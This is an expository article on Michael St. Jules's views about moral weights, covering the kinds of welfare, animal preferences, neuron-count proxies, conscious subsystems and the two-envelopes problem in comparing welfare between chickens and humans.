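# Michael St. Jules on moral weights and comparing welfare across species

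## What moral weights measure and the four kinds of welfare behind them

A donor with $1,000 can pay for nets that protect children from malaria or for campaigns that get hens out of cages. To decide which would do more good, the donor has to compare helping a chicken with helping a human. In October 2024, the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing where money and effort do the most good, held a week-long debate on this problem. *Discussion thread: Animal Welfare vs. Global Health Debate Week* collected readers' views on whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animals or on global health.

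A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Its welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at one time. Its moral weight is the factor by which we multiply its measured welfare when comparing it with that of others. Suppose a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, her moral weight is one tenth, and a reform raises her welfare by a fifth of her range. A year of the reform for one hen then counts as much as raising one human's welfare by a fiftieth of the human range for a year. If the hen's moral weight were a hundredth instead, the reform would have to reach ten times as many hens to do the same good.

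Michael St. Jules, whose forum profile lists philosophy of mind, moral weights and preference-based views among current interests, has worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The main writings on the subject are a 2022 paper with Bob Fischer and Adam Shriver on conscious subsystems (parts of a brain with their own experiences that the reporting subject cannot access) and *Welfare and moral weights* (2024), a sequence of seven forum posts by St. Jules alone. In the sequence's introduction, *Sequence overview*, St. Jules (2024) warned that effective altruists and their organisations may be making "important conceptual or methodological errors" when they set priorities between moral patients. One possible error can occur before anyone assigns a number, because a weight multiplies measured welfare and people mean several different things by welfare.

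### Four kinds of subjective welfare

St. Jules writes about subjective welfare, whose value depends wholly or mainly on the perspective or mental states of the being who has it. Of its four kinds, hedonic states and felt desires are feelings, belief-like preferences are judgements, and choice-based preferences are choices. St. Jules assumes that these states count only if the being experiences them consciously, or could in the right circumstances. Just being aware of a bad state is not enough, because a person can notice someone else's distress without feeling distressed, and a system that observed its own negative states in the same detached way would not feel bad either.

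Hedonic states are conscious feelings of pleasure or unpleasantness, such as the sting of a burn, shame, or the enjoyment of a joke. St. Jules is unsure whether there is a basis for comparing them between individuals in general. The most promising basis is the size of the mental causes, effects or components that the feeling requires. For example, pessimism often accompanies feeling bad, but it is the wrong thing to measure if a being could feel just as bad without it.

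A felt desire is a conscious pull towards something or away from it, as in hunger or fear. St. Jules suggests that motivational salience, a stimulus's power to draw attention because it is wanted or feared, may define these desires. A desire's strength could then be measured by how hard it pulls on attention, or how much it resists the individual's efforts to attend to something else. But the pull may make sense only relative to each individual's own maximum. If fear takes up nine tenths of a hen's attention and grief takes up nine tenths of a widower's, the amounts of attention may still differ. Counting the items a mind can hold in awareness might supply a common unit, but St. Jules sees no clear reason why richer sensory experience would make a desire feel more intense.

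Belief-like preferences are judgements or beliefs that something is good, bad, better or worse. Examples include judging that a 10% chance of dying tomorrow is better than a lifetime of severe chronic pain, believing that lying is wrong, and believing that your life is going well. The last of these is a global preference, which is about a life or the world as a whole. A local preference is about something narrower, such as wanting this afternoon's meeting to go well.

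Here St. Jules doubts that comparison works even between humans. A satisfactory method would have to respect what each person would endorse on reflection and avoid giving some people vastly larger stakes than others, but these demands conflict. For example, a successful utilitarian judges lives by their effect on total welfare, while a strict deontologist holds that certain acts are forbidden whatever the results. Each can sincerely judge their own life to be far better than the other's, and each may see far more at stake on their own view. If we respect both judgements, we have no neutral scale for comparing them.

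Survey evidence supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. Redfern and colleagues (2019), of the research firm IDinsight, asked people in Ghana and Kenya to choose between saving a child's life in their community and giving the community cash. Some 38% still preferred saving the life at the survey's maximum of $10 million. Of those who chose the cash at a lower amount, 54% did so at less than $30,000. Part of that spread could come from differences in what cash is worth to people, so the figures do not prove that a common scale is missing. However, some respondents rejected the comparison itself on moral grounds, which is harder to explain by differences in the value of cash.

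Researchers often get around the problem by using a fixed scale. They ask standard questions about life satisfaction, or count quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. St. Jules objects that the same score need not be worth the same to two people. Parents of young children, for instance, tend to be less willing to give up years of life for better health, probably because they value those years more. Introspection doesn't obviously help either. A man can tell that he would rather secure his father's health than do the laundry, but he may not be able to tell by introspection *how much* he prefers it, and he seldom needs to know in order to choose.

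Choice-based preferences are what a being chooses or would choose, such as an apple over an orange. St. Jules counts only choices under voluntary control, which leaves out reflexes like pulling a hand from a flame. Comparing human choices raises the same difficulties as comparing beliefs about value, because the choices partly express those beliefs.

St. Jules gives these preferences little or no importance in themselves, following an argument by the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2019). Heathwood imagines a being that achieves its goals but is not at all invested in them. It plays chess to win, as IBM's Deep Blue did, without any enthusiasm for winning or dislike of losing, and it seems to get nothing out of a victory. St. Jules considers a similar case, a conscious planner to whom nothing feels good or bad and who believes that nothing matters, and cannot see how thwarting its plans would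 be a loss to it. A further reason is that people with locked-in syndrome can hardly move, but their inability to act does not seem to reduce how much things can matter to them. St. Jules acknowledges that, on some theories of belief, having a goal and acting on it already amounts to believing, in a thin sense, that the goal matters, so Heathwood's chess player might matter a little.

### Why one kind cannot stand in for another

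The four kinds of welfare usually occur together. People tend to want what they enjoy and to approve of what they want. One reader of St. Jules's post suggested that the first three might be different views of the same thing, with choices as their result. St. Jules replied that introspection and experiments have shown that they can occur separately.

An addict can crave a drug, get little pleasure from it and believe it would be better to stop. A person with motivational anhedonia may no longer feel drawn to things they would still enjoy. In two drug studies that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge cites, suppressing the brain's dopamine systems lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted a drug, but not of how pleasurable it was. Experimenters have also manipulated related circuits in rats so that the animals compulsively sought out electric shocks that still appeared to hurt them. Physical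 pain may be an exception, since Shriver has argued that in humans and rats its unpleasantness does not occur separately from the desire to escape it. Even if that is right, the same may not be true of other unpleasant experiences or other kinds of minds.

If researchers measure the strength of desires by the pleasure that satisfying them brings, the addict's craving comes out as almost nothing. A worse mistake is to use a measure that misses a moral patient altogether. Measuring welfare only by beliefs about value would give zero to an animal that suffers but has no such beliefs. A being that has those beliefs but no feelings would also get zero if researchers measured only feelings.

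St. Jules therefore leans towards counting hedonic states, felt desires and belief-like preferences together, but concedes that there may be no non-arbitrary rate at which to trade one against another, even within a single person. The philosopher Luke Roelofs (2022) offers a way to unify the three. For Roelofs, what counts morally is consciousness suited to motivating, in which some prospect seems attractive or some response seems called for. A being that could never act on its pains would still qualify. On this view, pleasure, craving and moral conviction are all ways in which things seem good or bad to a subject, or seem to give reasons for acting.

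The proposal offers an appealing explanation of why three such different states all matter, but it doesn't help measure them. If a pain matters only because of what it shares with a moral conviction, and convictions are hard to compare, then unifying the states could make pains harder to compare too. St. Jules notes this consequence but doesn't resolve it.

### Suffering as unpleasantness plus desire

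Suffering probably involves at least unpleasantness and desire, with desire understood as motivational salience. St. Jules supports this by asking readers to imagine an unpleasant experience that has little or no effect on their attention, so that they could easily ignore it, its cause and any remedy. Most people would call this mild suffering at most. The dopamine studies suggest that pleasure can occur without much desire, so its opposite is unpleasantness alone rather than suffering.

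Others have questioned the pairing of pleasure and pain on different grounds. Massin (2014) argues in *Pleasure and Its Contraries* that pleasure has two natural contraries, unpleasure and hedonic indifference, and that pain is neither. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering goes further than St. Jules, arguing that no positive feeling, whether joy, love or awe, is the opposite of suffering or even of discomfort in how it feels. St. Jules still holds that pleasure has a true opposite.

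One commenter proposed instead that suffering is displeasure plus involuntary attention to it, with the wanting coming afterwards. The commenter pointed out that a watch beeping in a silent room seizes attention without anyone having to want anything. St. Jules answered that a beep works through a different mechanism driven by the stimulus itself, whereas motivational salience depends on what the individual wants or fears and can also force attention away from an unpleasant thought. Another reader objected that watching a beetle struggle on its back can cause sadness without any unpleasant sensation. St. Jules doesn't consider this a counterexample, because the sadness is itself unpleasant even though the sight is not.

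If the analysis is right, episodes of suffering can vary independently in how unpleasant they are and how strongly they command attention. Expressing an episode's badness as a single number then requires a rule for combining these two intensities. A welfare range depends on such a rule because it runs from worst to best on one scale.

### Whether animals have beliefs about value

St. Jules argues that the case for limiting preferences of the judging kind to humans is weaker than it looks. Many people accept that a pig can feel pain but think only humans have these preferences. If they are right, and these preferences carry most of the value in a life, then a pig's life has much less value than a human's.

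On several accounts of belief, believing that something is bad means representing it negatively, being motivated to avoid it, or otherwise acting as if it were bad. Conscious unpleasantness and aversion seem to involve these things, so an animal in pain would judge its situation to be bad simply by feeling the pain.

St. Jules also considers stricter accounts. One requires the animal to consciously think "this is bad", but some otherwise ordinary people report having no inner speech, and saying "Ow!" aloud expresses the judgement just as well. Another requires the animal to monitor its own certainty. There is evidence of varying strength for such monitoring in monkeys, rats, pigeons and some invertebrates, although it could be unconscious. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's account of self-government requires acting on principles, which many humans fail to do when they act on intuition.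 The requirement of a general concept of a reason, covering both attraction and aversion, is harder to dismiss. St. Jules knows of no evidence either way on whether any animal has such a concept.

The basic case also faces an objection. A person can find work unpleasant while believing that it is good, and if the feeling is a belief too, that person holds contradictory beliefs. St. Jules replies that the feeling and the belief may concern different aspects of work, or come from separate systems in the brain, and that people hold inconsistent beliefs anyway. Another reply is that feelings are only appearances, which a being weighs before it believes anything. This reply gives up the claim that a feeling is a belief, so it supports the case for animals only if appearances of value are enough.

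The most direct evidence comes from testing whether an animal can pick out a bad feeling as such. Carey and Fry (1995) trained pigs to press two levers for food. After receiving a drug that causes anxiety, a pig had to press one lever repeatedly, and without the drug it had to alternate between the two. The pigs learned this, and then pressed the one lever repeatedly when something other than the drug had made them anxious.

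Researchers have run many more such experiments on rats. The rats learned to tell an injection of PTZ, which induces anxiety, from an injection of salt water. They could do this even at doses too low to cause convulsions, so they weren't relying on the convulsions PTZ causes at high doses. Anti-anxiety drugs stopped them from telling the injections apart, but anticonvulsants that don't relieve anxiety did not. The rats also gave the response they had learned for PTZ during drug withdrawal, after exposure to a predator, under restraint and after defeat by a rival male. These situations fairly clearly have anxiety in common.

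Mason and Lavery (2022) caution that the rats might have pressed the correct lever without feeling anxiety, through something like blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas guess correctly about things they report not seeing. Pigeons without a cerebrum can learn to use coloured lights as cues, and humans can use images that they never consciously see. St. Jules also found no studies that tested whether an animal treats anxiety as similar to pain, hunger or disgust, which would come closer to testing for a general concept of *bad*.

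St. Jules estimates how likely different animals are to have belief-like preferences, but calls putting numbers on this fairly arbitrary. The estimate for mammals in general starts with an 80–95% chance that they have conscious hedonic states and felt desires, and a 30–80% chance that such feelings are enough for belief-like preferences. Multiplying these gives 24–76%. Because even rats show more than bare feeling, St. Jules raises the estimate to 40–90% for mammals, and gives 30–80% for birds. For fish, insects and other groups, the estimate is at least 30–80% of the probability one assigns to their having conscious feelings.

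Much of the width of these ranges comes from uncertainty about the definition, which more experiments on rats would not remove. A reader who thinks the definition requires a concept of a reason, or the ability to attribute beliefs to oneself, should give estimates well below these ranges. Global preferences are an even harder case. The philosopher Michael Plant (2020) argues that judging one's life as a whole requires self-awareness, and proposes recognising oneself in a mirror as a minimum, which few species can do. St. Jules responds with the example of a person whose amnesia is so severe that they can judge their life only by how they feel now. Animals might have similarly short-sighted global preferences, though St. Jules thinks the example only keeps that possibility open.

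### The argument on non-hedonistic views

During the debate week, *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* (2024) used credences like these to argue for funding global health. The argument depended on uncertainty about hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering count. The poster was unsure how much pleasure the people saved by health charities would have, and much surer that they want to live. The post's toy example gives hedonism a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, global health yields 1 unit of value and animal welfare 500. If it is false, global health yields 1,000 units and animal welfare 1. Global health therefore has the higher expected value, 500.5 units to 250.5.

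The second half of that example assumes that animals hardly matter if hedonism is false. St. Jules disputed this in a comment below the post and expanded the reply as *Animals matter a lot on non-hedonistic views* (2024), which argues that it is not too unlikely that animals have whatever non-hedonic states a reader values. Chickens probably have conscious desires and preferences, and there is a decent chance that shrimp and insects do. If so, those states might be at least a modest fraction as strong as they are in humans, as measured by their effects on attention, for instance. Or there might be no way to compare their strength across species. One option then is to stipulate that every individual's range is the same size. Spending on animals would compare very well under that rule, because a dollar spent on them reaches far more individuals. The other option is to favour neither side and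 look only for Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit some and harm none.

The branches support quite different conclusions. Equalising the ranges gives animals great importance, but only by using the kind of normalisation that St. Jules says fails to justify comparisons between people. The Pareto option doesn't settle whether the next dollar should go to hens or to children. Most of the positive case therefore depends on attention.

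St. Jules also challenges a common intuition that favors humans. Many parents would endure intense suffering for their children, and few animals seem willing to endure as much for anything. If desires are measured against each individual's aversion to its own suffering, human desires come out much stronger. St. Jules objects that this unit is arbitrary, and that people who discount their own pain may simply care less about pain. The method also can't measure the desires of a being that can't suffer. Among humans, it gives the most weight to fanatics, whose causes matter most to them relative to their own suffering. St. Jules admits that the objection equally blocks an argument for animals that starts from how much humans mind suffering.

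The expanded post drew no comments, but St. Jules and the poster had exchanged several under the original, *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*. The poster started from an estimate, based on Rethink Priorities' moral weights, that cage-free campaigns do about 100 times as much good per dollar as a leading malaria charity. Comparing the campaigns with the best health advocacy instead cut that advantage by a factor of ten, and a lower estimate for the next dollar of animal funding cut it by another factor of three. That left an advantage of about 3.3 for animals, still on hedonistic assumptions. St. Jules mostly accepted the adjustments but thought the starting figure was too low because it understates how bad pain is. They disagreed about how to compare humans and animals without hedonism. The poster thought humans would then have more at stake, and pointed to how few people would enter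 an experience machine that guaranteed maximum pleasure at the cost of everything else in their lives.

St. Jules proposed weighing desires by how strongly they hold attention, which would give great weight to intense suffering and considerable weight to animals. The poster objected with an example from the dentist. When the anaesthetic failed, they kept flinching although they wanted to keep still and knew that flinching would mean more pain later. "My forebrain understood this, my hindbrain is dumb," they wrote. They argued that a flinch commands attention but isn't a preference in the usual sense. St. Jules replied that the flinch was probably driven by the stimulus, like the reaction to a sudden noise, and that only motivational salience and deliberate attention carry moral weight. This distinction addresses the flinch but is less helpful with addiction, which the poster also mentioned,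 because a craving is itself a form of motivational salience.

The poster's deeper complaint was that St. Jules seemed to favour attention because it is measurable rather than because it matters most. When numbers seem to leave out what matters, the poster falls back on common-sense morality and is then less willing to trade human lives for animal welfare. St. Jules denied discounting preferences that nobody can measure, arguing that if there is no basis for comparing animals' preferences with humans', no fact makes the animals' preferences less important.

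## Neuron counts, other proxies and the possibility of many minds in one brain

Comparing desires by how strongly they pull on attention requires estimating how strong that pull can get in a hen or a shrimp. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable traits that serve as indirect evidence of a welfare range. The best-known attempt is Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which assumed hedonism and conducted its research from May 2021 to October 2022.

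### From traits to welfare ranges

Bob Fischer's team listed traits that might bear on how intense an animal's feelings can get, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour. The team looked for published evidence of each trait in each species, scored the species, and used several models to turn the scores into fractions of the human welfare range. *Weighing Animal Worth* (2023), a sceptical blog post, gives some of the results as the number of animals that equal one human: 3 chickens, 11 carp, 14 bees or 32 shrimp. On these figures, a happy year for twelve carp is worth more than a happy year for one person.

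Fischer later turned the project into a book, and wrote in *New open access book Weighing Animal Welfare* that the basic method had stayed the same, though the book puts a shrimp's welfare range at 8% of a human's, up from about 3%. Fischer also stressed that the project estimates how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be, and that these estimates are moral weights only on controversial assumptions. Nick Laing had criticised the project in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024), where a member of the team replied that readers who see pleasure and pain as just one component of welfare should treat the numbers as a baseline and adjust them.

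*Weighing Animal Worth* raises the separate worry that people who choose to study animals' moral weight tend to value animals highly from the start. Modest changes to the weights can reverse a conclusion. For example, one analysis found that the growing suffering of livestock outweighs the growing welfare of humans. If animals' weights were a third as large, total welfare would be roughly flat, and if they were a tenth as large, it would be rising.

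A biased starting point doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong. Laing objects more specifically that the project largely disregarded neuron counts and used a scoring system that made tiny weights very unlikely. An animal that shares a fair number of the listed traits with humans can hardly receive a weight of a millionth of a human's, which is roughly the ratio of a shrimp's neurons to a human's. The book's figure for shrimp is about 80,000 times higher than that ratio. St. Jules worked on this part of the problem as an associate researcher and co-wrote the project's paper on conscious subsystems.

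### Amounts and shares

The intensity of a feeling might depend on how many of the relevant neurons are firing or how strongly the feeling holds attention. It might also depend on just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes an individual can detect. A pain's intensity would then be the number of these steps between it and indifference.

Each of these measures can be taken as an absolute amount or as a share of the individual's own maximum. Suppose a person can distinguish 100 steps of pain and a hen only 20. The hen's worst pain is like the person's twentieth step if we count steps, but as bad as the person's worst pain if we use shares. The same choice arises with neurons and attention.

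In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024), St. Jules uses this point to argue against the idea that a steep enough scale must favour humans. If each further step of pain doubles its badness and we count the steps in absolute terms, the person's worst pain is 2⁸⁰ times as bad as the hen's, or about a million billion billion times. But the same curve fits human pain just as well when drawn in percentages of the human maximum. If we then apply it to the hen in percentages of her own maximum, the difference disappears. Someone who gives this second reading a 10% chance should give the hen an expected range of at least a tenth of a human's, with the human range as the fixed unit, however steep the curve. St. Jules also gives at least a 5% chance that a burn or broken bone makes a chicken suffer about as intensely as a comparable injury makes a human suffer.

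It is much less clear whether shares are the right measure. In an earlier Rethink Priorities report, *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, Jason Schukraft considered the suggestion that a few firing neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to an animal with a tiny brain. He found little evidence that pain depends on the proportion of pain neurons firing. He was equally sceptical that insects have only the faintest feelings, because such feelings would motivate an animal poorly. One possible reply is that faint feelings are enough to motivate an insect if all its feelings are faint, but Schukraft doubted that this was coherent, since it treats intensity as absolute and motivation as relative. He concluded that there is no good measure of intensity across species yet, although gamma-band brain rhythms may track pain in humans and other mammals.

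In the comments on that report, St. Jules argued against simple proportions by comparing a brain in which some neurons stay silent during a pain with the same brain after the silent neurons are removed. A larger proportion of neurons fires in the second brain, but the same neurons fire in the same way. The pain should therefore be the same, so proportion can't be what matters when everything else is equal. Schukraft replied that brains are too complicated for such thought experiments to settle much. St. Jules agreed that the result might be close to useless in practice, because real brains differ in many other ways and evolution may readjust the intensity of pain as brains grow.

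Another of St. Jules's thought experiments shows how this readjustment might work. If N copies of a brain were connected to the same inputs and outputs, the combined system would overreact to everything. Evolution could correct this by making the feelings weaker or by making behaviour less sensitive to them. Weakening the feelings alone would return the total intensity to that of one brain, while reducing sensitivity alone would leave it N times as great. If the correction were divided equally between the two, the total would be the square root of N times as great, so a brain 400 times as large would have 20 times the intensity. St. Jules called the symmetry behind this equal division very speculative and noted that splitting the process into more stages gives a different answer.

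St. Jules gives little weight to neuron count in itself. The main reason to doubt that an insect suffers is that it may lack some function that suffering requires, or have only a rudimentary form of it, and more neurons performing the same functions would not remove that doubt. But St. Jules isn't confident enough to rule out neuron count altogether, and it may be indirect evidence of how fully a brain performs the functions that matter. Neuron count would matter far more if brains with more neurons contained more minds.

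### The argument for conscious subsystems

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine an argument with two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. Any part that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.

If both are true, our brains contain experiences that we cannot report.

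The second premise draws on a 1978 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a larger system. Suppose everyone in China gets a radio and, by exchanging signals, they reproduce the workings of your mind for an hour. If functionalism is true, the whole system has your mental states. The people in it presumably stay conscious too, so one conscious mind can be made up of others. Block took this as a reason to reject functionalism. Many consciousness researchers instead add a rule that no conscious system can contain another. Others accept that the system would be conscious, and so accept something like the second premise.

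Support for the first premise comes partly from an argument St. Jules made in 2020. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many of its subsystems. But a single region can also broadcast a signal to its own parts. Unless there is something special about reaching the whole brain, that region should be conscious too. St. Jules argued that integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory have similar implications once we drop assumptions that seem to serve only to block them. The researcher Carl Shulman reached the premise by reasoning that human brains contain many parts at least as complex as an insect's brain, so anyone who gives insects some chance of being conscious should give those parts some chance too.

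Even low credences in these premises can have large effects. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million, a ratio of roughly 400. Suppose that, if both premises are true, a brain has one conscious subject for every 220 million neurons, and give each premise a credence of 0.2. The chance that both are true is 0.04. The expected number of subjects in a human brain is then 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17, compared with one in a chicken's. If every subject in a human brain feels pain when the person reports it, the expected good of relieving that pain is about 17 times that of relieving a similar pain in a chicken.

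The expected number of subjects is larger for smaller subsystems. Some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and a human brain could hold 8.6 million groups of that size. With a credence of 0.05 in each premise and in the claim that groups this small are conscious, the expected number of subjects in a human brain is about 1,076. With a credence of 0.2 in all three, it is about 68,801.

### What follows if the argument works

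But the same reasoning gives each chicken about 177 expected subjects at the higher credences. This reduces the human advantage from a factor of tens of thousands to about 389, almost exactly the ratio of human to chicken neurons.

Fischer and colleagues argue that an advantage of this size would still leave the best animal charities ahead. They cite estimates that, if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, corporate campaigns for chickens do about 5,000, 10,000 or 30,000 to 45,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Even if the lowest estimate is ten times too high, the campaigns would do 500 times as much good, which is more than the 400-fold advantage.

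That margin is thin. The estimate of 100 times from the 2024 debate assumed that a chicken's welfare range is about a third of a human's, so it corresponds to roughly 300 with equal weights. Dividing that by 400 would put the malaria charity slightly ahead. St. Jules thinks the figure of 100 is too low, and if he is right, some of the margin returns. With an expected ratio of only 17, helping chickens comes out well ahead on any of these figures.

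Subsystems could even simplify the case for animals. The person who reports pleasure and pain would have most of what a human brain feels only if each of the 8.6 million small groups felt things millions of times less intensely than that person does. Fischer and colleagues know of no theory that predicts such a gap. If the gap is much smaller, hidden subjects account for most of the value in both species, and we can count them instead of making the difficult comparison between a hen's feelings and a person's.

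Small invertebrates might gain the most, because theories that allow consciousness in a few thousand neurons also make it more likely that mites and ants are conscious. An average human body carries 1.5 to 2.5 million mites, which together have about 1% as many neurons as the person's brain. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the expected number of conscious systems on the body might therefore be at least about a tenth of the number in the brain. About 20 quadrillion ants are also alive at any moment. A donor who takes subsystems seriously because of expected value would have to take these animals seriously for the same reason.

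### Why the co-authors doubt the premises

Fischer and colleagues also think the argument is probably unsound. Most scientific theories of consciousness identify processes in the human brain that reliably accompany people's reports of experience. These theories don't imply that the same processes would produce consciousness elsewhere. For example, recurrent processing sends signals back to earlier stages of a system. Electrons also influence particles that influence them in turn, but nobody has found that this accompanies reports of experience. The theories would support the first premise only if read as explanations of what consciousness is, which is much more controversial.

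This reply is relevant to St. Jules's 2020 argument but does not refute it for anyone who accepts global workspace theory as an account of what consciousness is. They still need a reason why the broadcast must reach the whole brain.

Functionalism supports the idea of many minds in one human brain less than it first appears to. A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has enough for more than 400,000 groups of that size. But for a functionalist, a group of neurons must also have the right relationships to sensation, behaviour and other mental states. Evolution shaped a fly's brain to keep the fly alive, but it shaped each part of a human brain to contribute to one person's behaviour, so an equivalent of a fly's mind is unlikely to arise there by accident.

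Some functions that feelings may require, such as selective attention, also seem to operate across the whole brain. The pain of rejection depends on a high-level understanding of what has happened, and a brain probably forms few such representations at once. Extra neurons could instead help it perceive more sharply or distinguish more categories. If simple pains did occur in thousands of subsystems while the pain of rejection did not, the simple pains could together far outweigh it morally, which seems wrong to Fischer and colleagues.

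They recommend against acting on the hypothesis until there is better evidence. Their credences in it are low and could easily change, and someone could construct an opposite theory in which small brains have the most intense feelings because they lack the resources to control them. In the meantime, they suggest treating different types of brain neutrally, or at least limiting the share of resources that depends on the hypothesis. One reader objected that people in therapy and meditation already get reports from their subsystems. But any such report has to pass through the whole person's attention and speech, and the practice may create new experiences rather than reveal hidden ones.

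### Overlapping minds and the whale

The sums above assume that subsystems don't overlap. Luke Roelofs, the philosopher who proposed that moral value is based on consciousness suited to motivating, questioned this assumption in a comment on the paper. If one conscious thing can be part of another, there is no obvious reason to consider only separate parts. Once we allow overlap, the number of subjects may be indeterminate.

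Roelofs also offered better evidence for the first premise than any theory provides. People who have lost a cerebral hemisphere to surgery still report being conscious, so one hemisphere and the midbrain are enough for consciousness. An intact brain contains two such systems, which share the midbrain. Another reader cited the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time while the patient names and remembers objects.

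St. Jules, replying individually, accepted the point about overlap but thought the hemispheres would make little difference to priorities. The paper addressed claims that humans have hundreds or thousands of times as many subjects as other animals, and two or three per brain would not produce such a gap. St. Jules added that how to count overlapping systems is partly a moral question. Under one possible rule, if two parts and their combination are all conscious, we may count any two of the three. Under another, each neuron can help identify only one subject, although it may contribute to several. St. Jules expects reasonable rules like these to give a number of subjects that grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

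Without such rules, the number of subjects in a brain could be enormous. In the 2024 post, St. Jules is fairly confident that a whole brain is conscious and that the same brain minus one neuron, or even one electron, would be too. If we count these as separate moral patients, we can create more by removing different combinations of neurons, so the number of subjects might grow exponentially with the size of the brain. If each extra neuron doubled it, a brain with 33 more neurons than a human's would contain over eight billion times as many subjects. Even if we gave this view a tiny credence, a single whale with more neurons than a human could therefore outweigh all living humans combined in an expected value calculation.

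St. Jules rejects this result as absurd, arguing that the two nearly identical systems may both be conscious but that counting them separately is double counting, just as a cloud with vague edges isn't thousands of clouds. St. Jules also considers it too fanatical to let a tiny credence in explosive scaling decide everything. The appeal to absurdity is somewhat circular, as St. Jules partly acknowledges. The intuition that a whale can't matter so much developed among people who assumed one mind per brain, so it is weak evidence against a hypothesis that denies this assumption.

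Growth in proportion to neuron count is harder to dismiss. In a later comment about nematodes, St. Jules asked how many times a chicken's brain might separately perform some function that a nematode performs once with about 302 neurons. Averaging over the possible answers, using credences St. Jules finds plausible, tends to make expected moral weights roughly proportional to neuron counts. Nematodes could still matter a great deal because there are so many of them.

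This is compatible with the joint paper's low credences, as the paper's own method shows. With a credence of 0.05 in each of the three assumptions, a human has about 1,076 expected subjects and a chicken fewer than 4, a ratio of about 287. If hidden subjects feel as intensely as the main one, the ratio falls below 2 only when the combined credence drops to around one in ten million. Someone can therefore think hidden subjects very unlikely and still end up with weights close to the neuron ratio. A chicken would then count for about 1/130 as much as the Moral Weight Project's estimate implies. The joint paper avoids this conclusion by advising against maximising expected value with such fragile credences.

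In June 2025, when Laing asked on the forum whether someone should fund a new project on moral weights, St. Jules suggested that a few people could work on the main points of dispute instead of starting from scratch. The list began with developing and defending measures that scale with neuron counts, and also included the chance that invertebrates can feel pain so severe that they would take extreme risks to escape it. St. Jules offered to share unpublished models of conscious subsystems in chickens and humans.

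## Why St. Jules measures animal welfare in human units

Averaging over uncertain moral weights requires a unit, and changing the unit can reverse the result. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, raised this problem in 2018 with an example that St. Jules discusses in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. On average, a chicken counts for 0.5% of a human. A grant that helps 1,000 humans therefore does as much good as one that helps 200,000 chickens. It does less good than a grant that helps 300,000 chickens and more than one that helps 100,000.

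With the chicken as the unit, the same beliefs give a 50% chance that a human counts for 100 chickens and a 50% chance that a human counts for astronomically or infinitely many. The average of the two is so large that the grant helping humans has the higher expected value, however many chickens the other grant helps. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it, and St. Jules tries to supply one.

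### Why the two averages disagree

Let C be the value of improving a chicken's life and H the value of improving a human's. E[ ] stands for an expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Then:

E[C/H] = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.005

If E[H/C] were the inverse of this, it would be 200. In fact it is undefined, because half of the probability falls on a case in which we divide by zero. Replacing the zero with one billionth avoids the division but hardly helps:

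E[H/C] = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000,000,000 = 500,000,050

The mismatch arises because large values dominate an average, and C/H is large in the case that favours chickens while H/C is large in the case that favours humans. The two units give the same answer only to someone who is certain of the ratio. Whenever the ratio is positive and uncertain, E[C/H] × E[H/C] is greater than 1. St. Jules derives this from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions.

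In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had already compared the problem to an older puzzle about money. One envelope holds twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much as yours, which would mean that it holds 1.25 times as much on average and you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same reasoning to conclude that you should switch back.

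In Tomasik's moral version, you can help one human or two elephants. He assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and that you don't know whether to weight individuals equally or by neuron count. The two elephants are worth either two humans or half a human, which averages 1.25 humans, so helping the elephants looks better. But in elephant units, the human is worth either one elephant or four, which averages 2.5 elephants, so helping the human looks better. Tomasik thinks the money puzzle can be solved but the moral one can't, because different moral theories have no common unit of value.

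Comparing the elephants with the human requires knowing how much the human is worth on one theory compared with the other. localdeity, a reader on the forum LessWrong, showed this with dollar values. If the human is worth $100 on both theories, the elephants are worth $50 or $200, an average of $125. If the human is worth $100 on the neuron theory but only $1 on the equal-weight theory, the human averages $50.50 and the elephants $26. Each theory gives the same ratio of elephant to human value in both versions, but the elephants have the higher average in the first and the human has it in the second.

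### Human experience as the fixed point

St. Jules argues that human welfare is worth the same whichever theory of its nature is true, because we value our own experiences directly. A burn seems just as bad to the person who has it, whatever they believe or learn about how the brain produces pain. Learning that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion doesn't make headaches matter less, just as water didn't become more important to life when chemists found that it was H₂O.

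If this is right, most uncertainty about a chicken's welfare is empirical. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied moral patienthood for Open Philanthropy, described spraining an ankle at soccer and feeling nothing for five seconds, then a rush of pain. He hoped that nothing like "whatever this is" happens to fish. St. Jules takes this as an example of using the human unit, because Muehlhauser knows how bad the pain is without knowing what it is, and wonders whether fish have it too. His uncertainty about fish is like uncertainty about how common a disease is, so he can average over the possibilities as usual while holding H constant.

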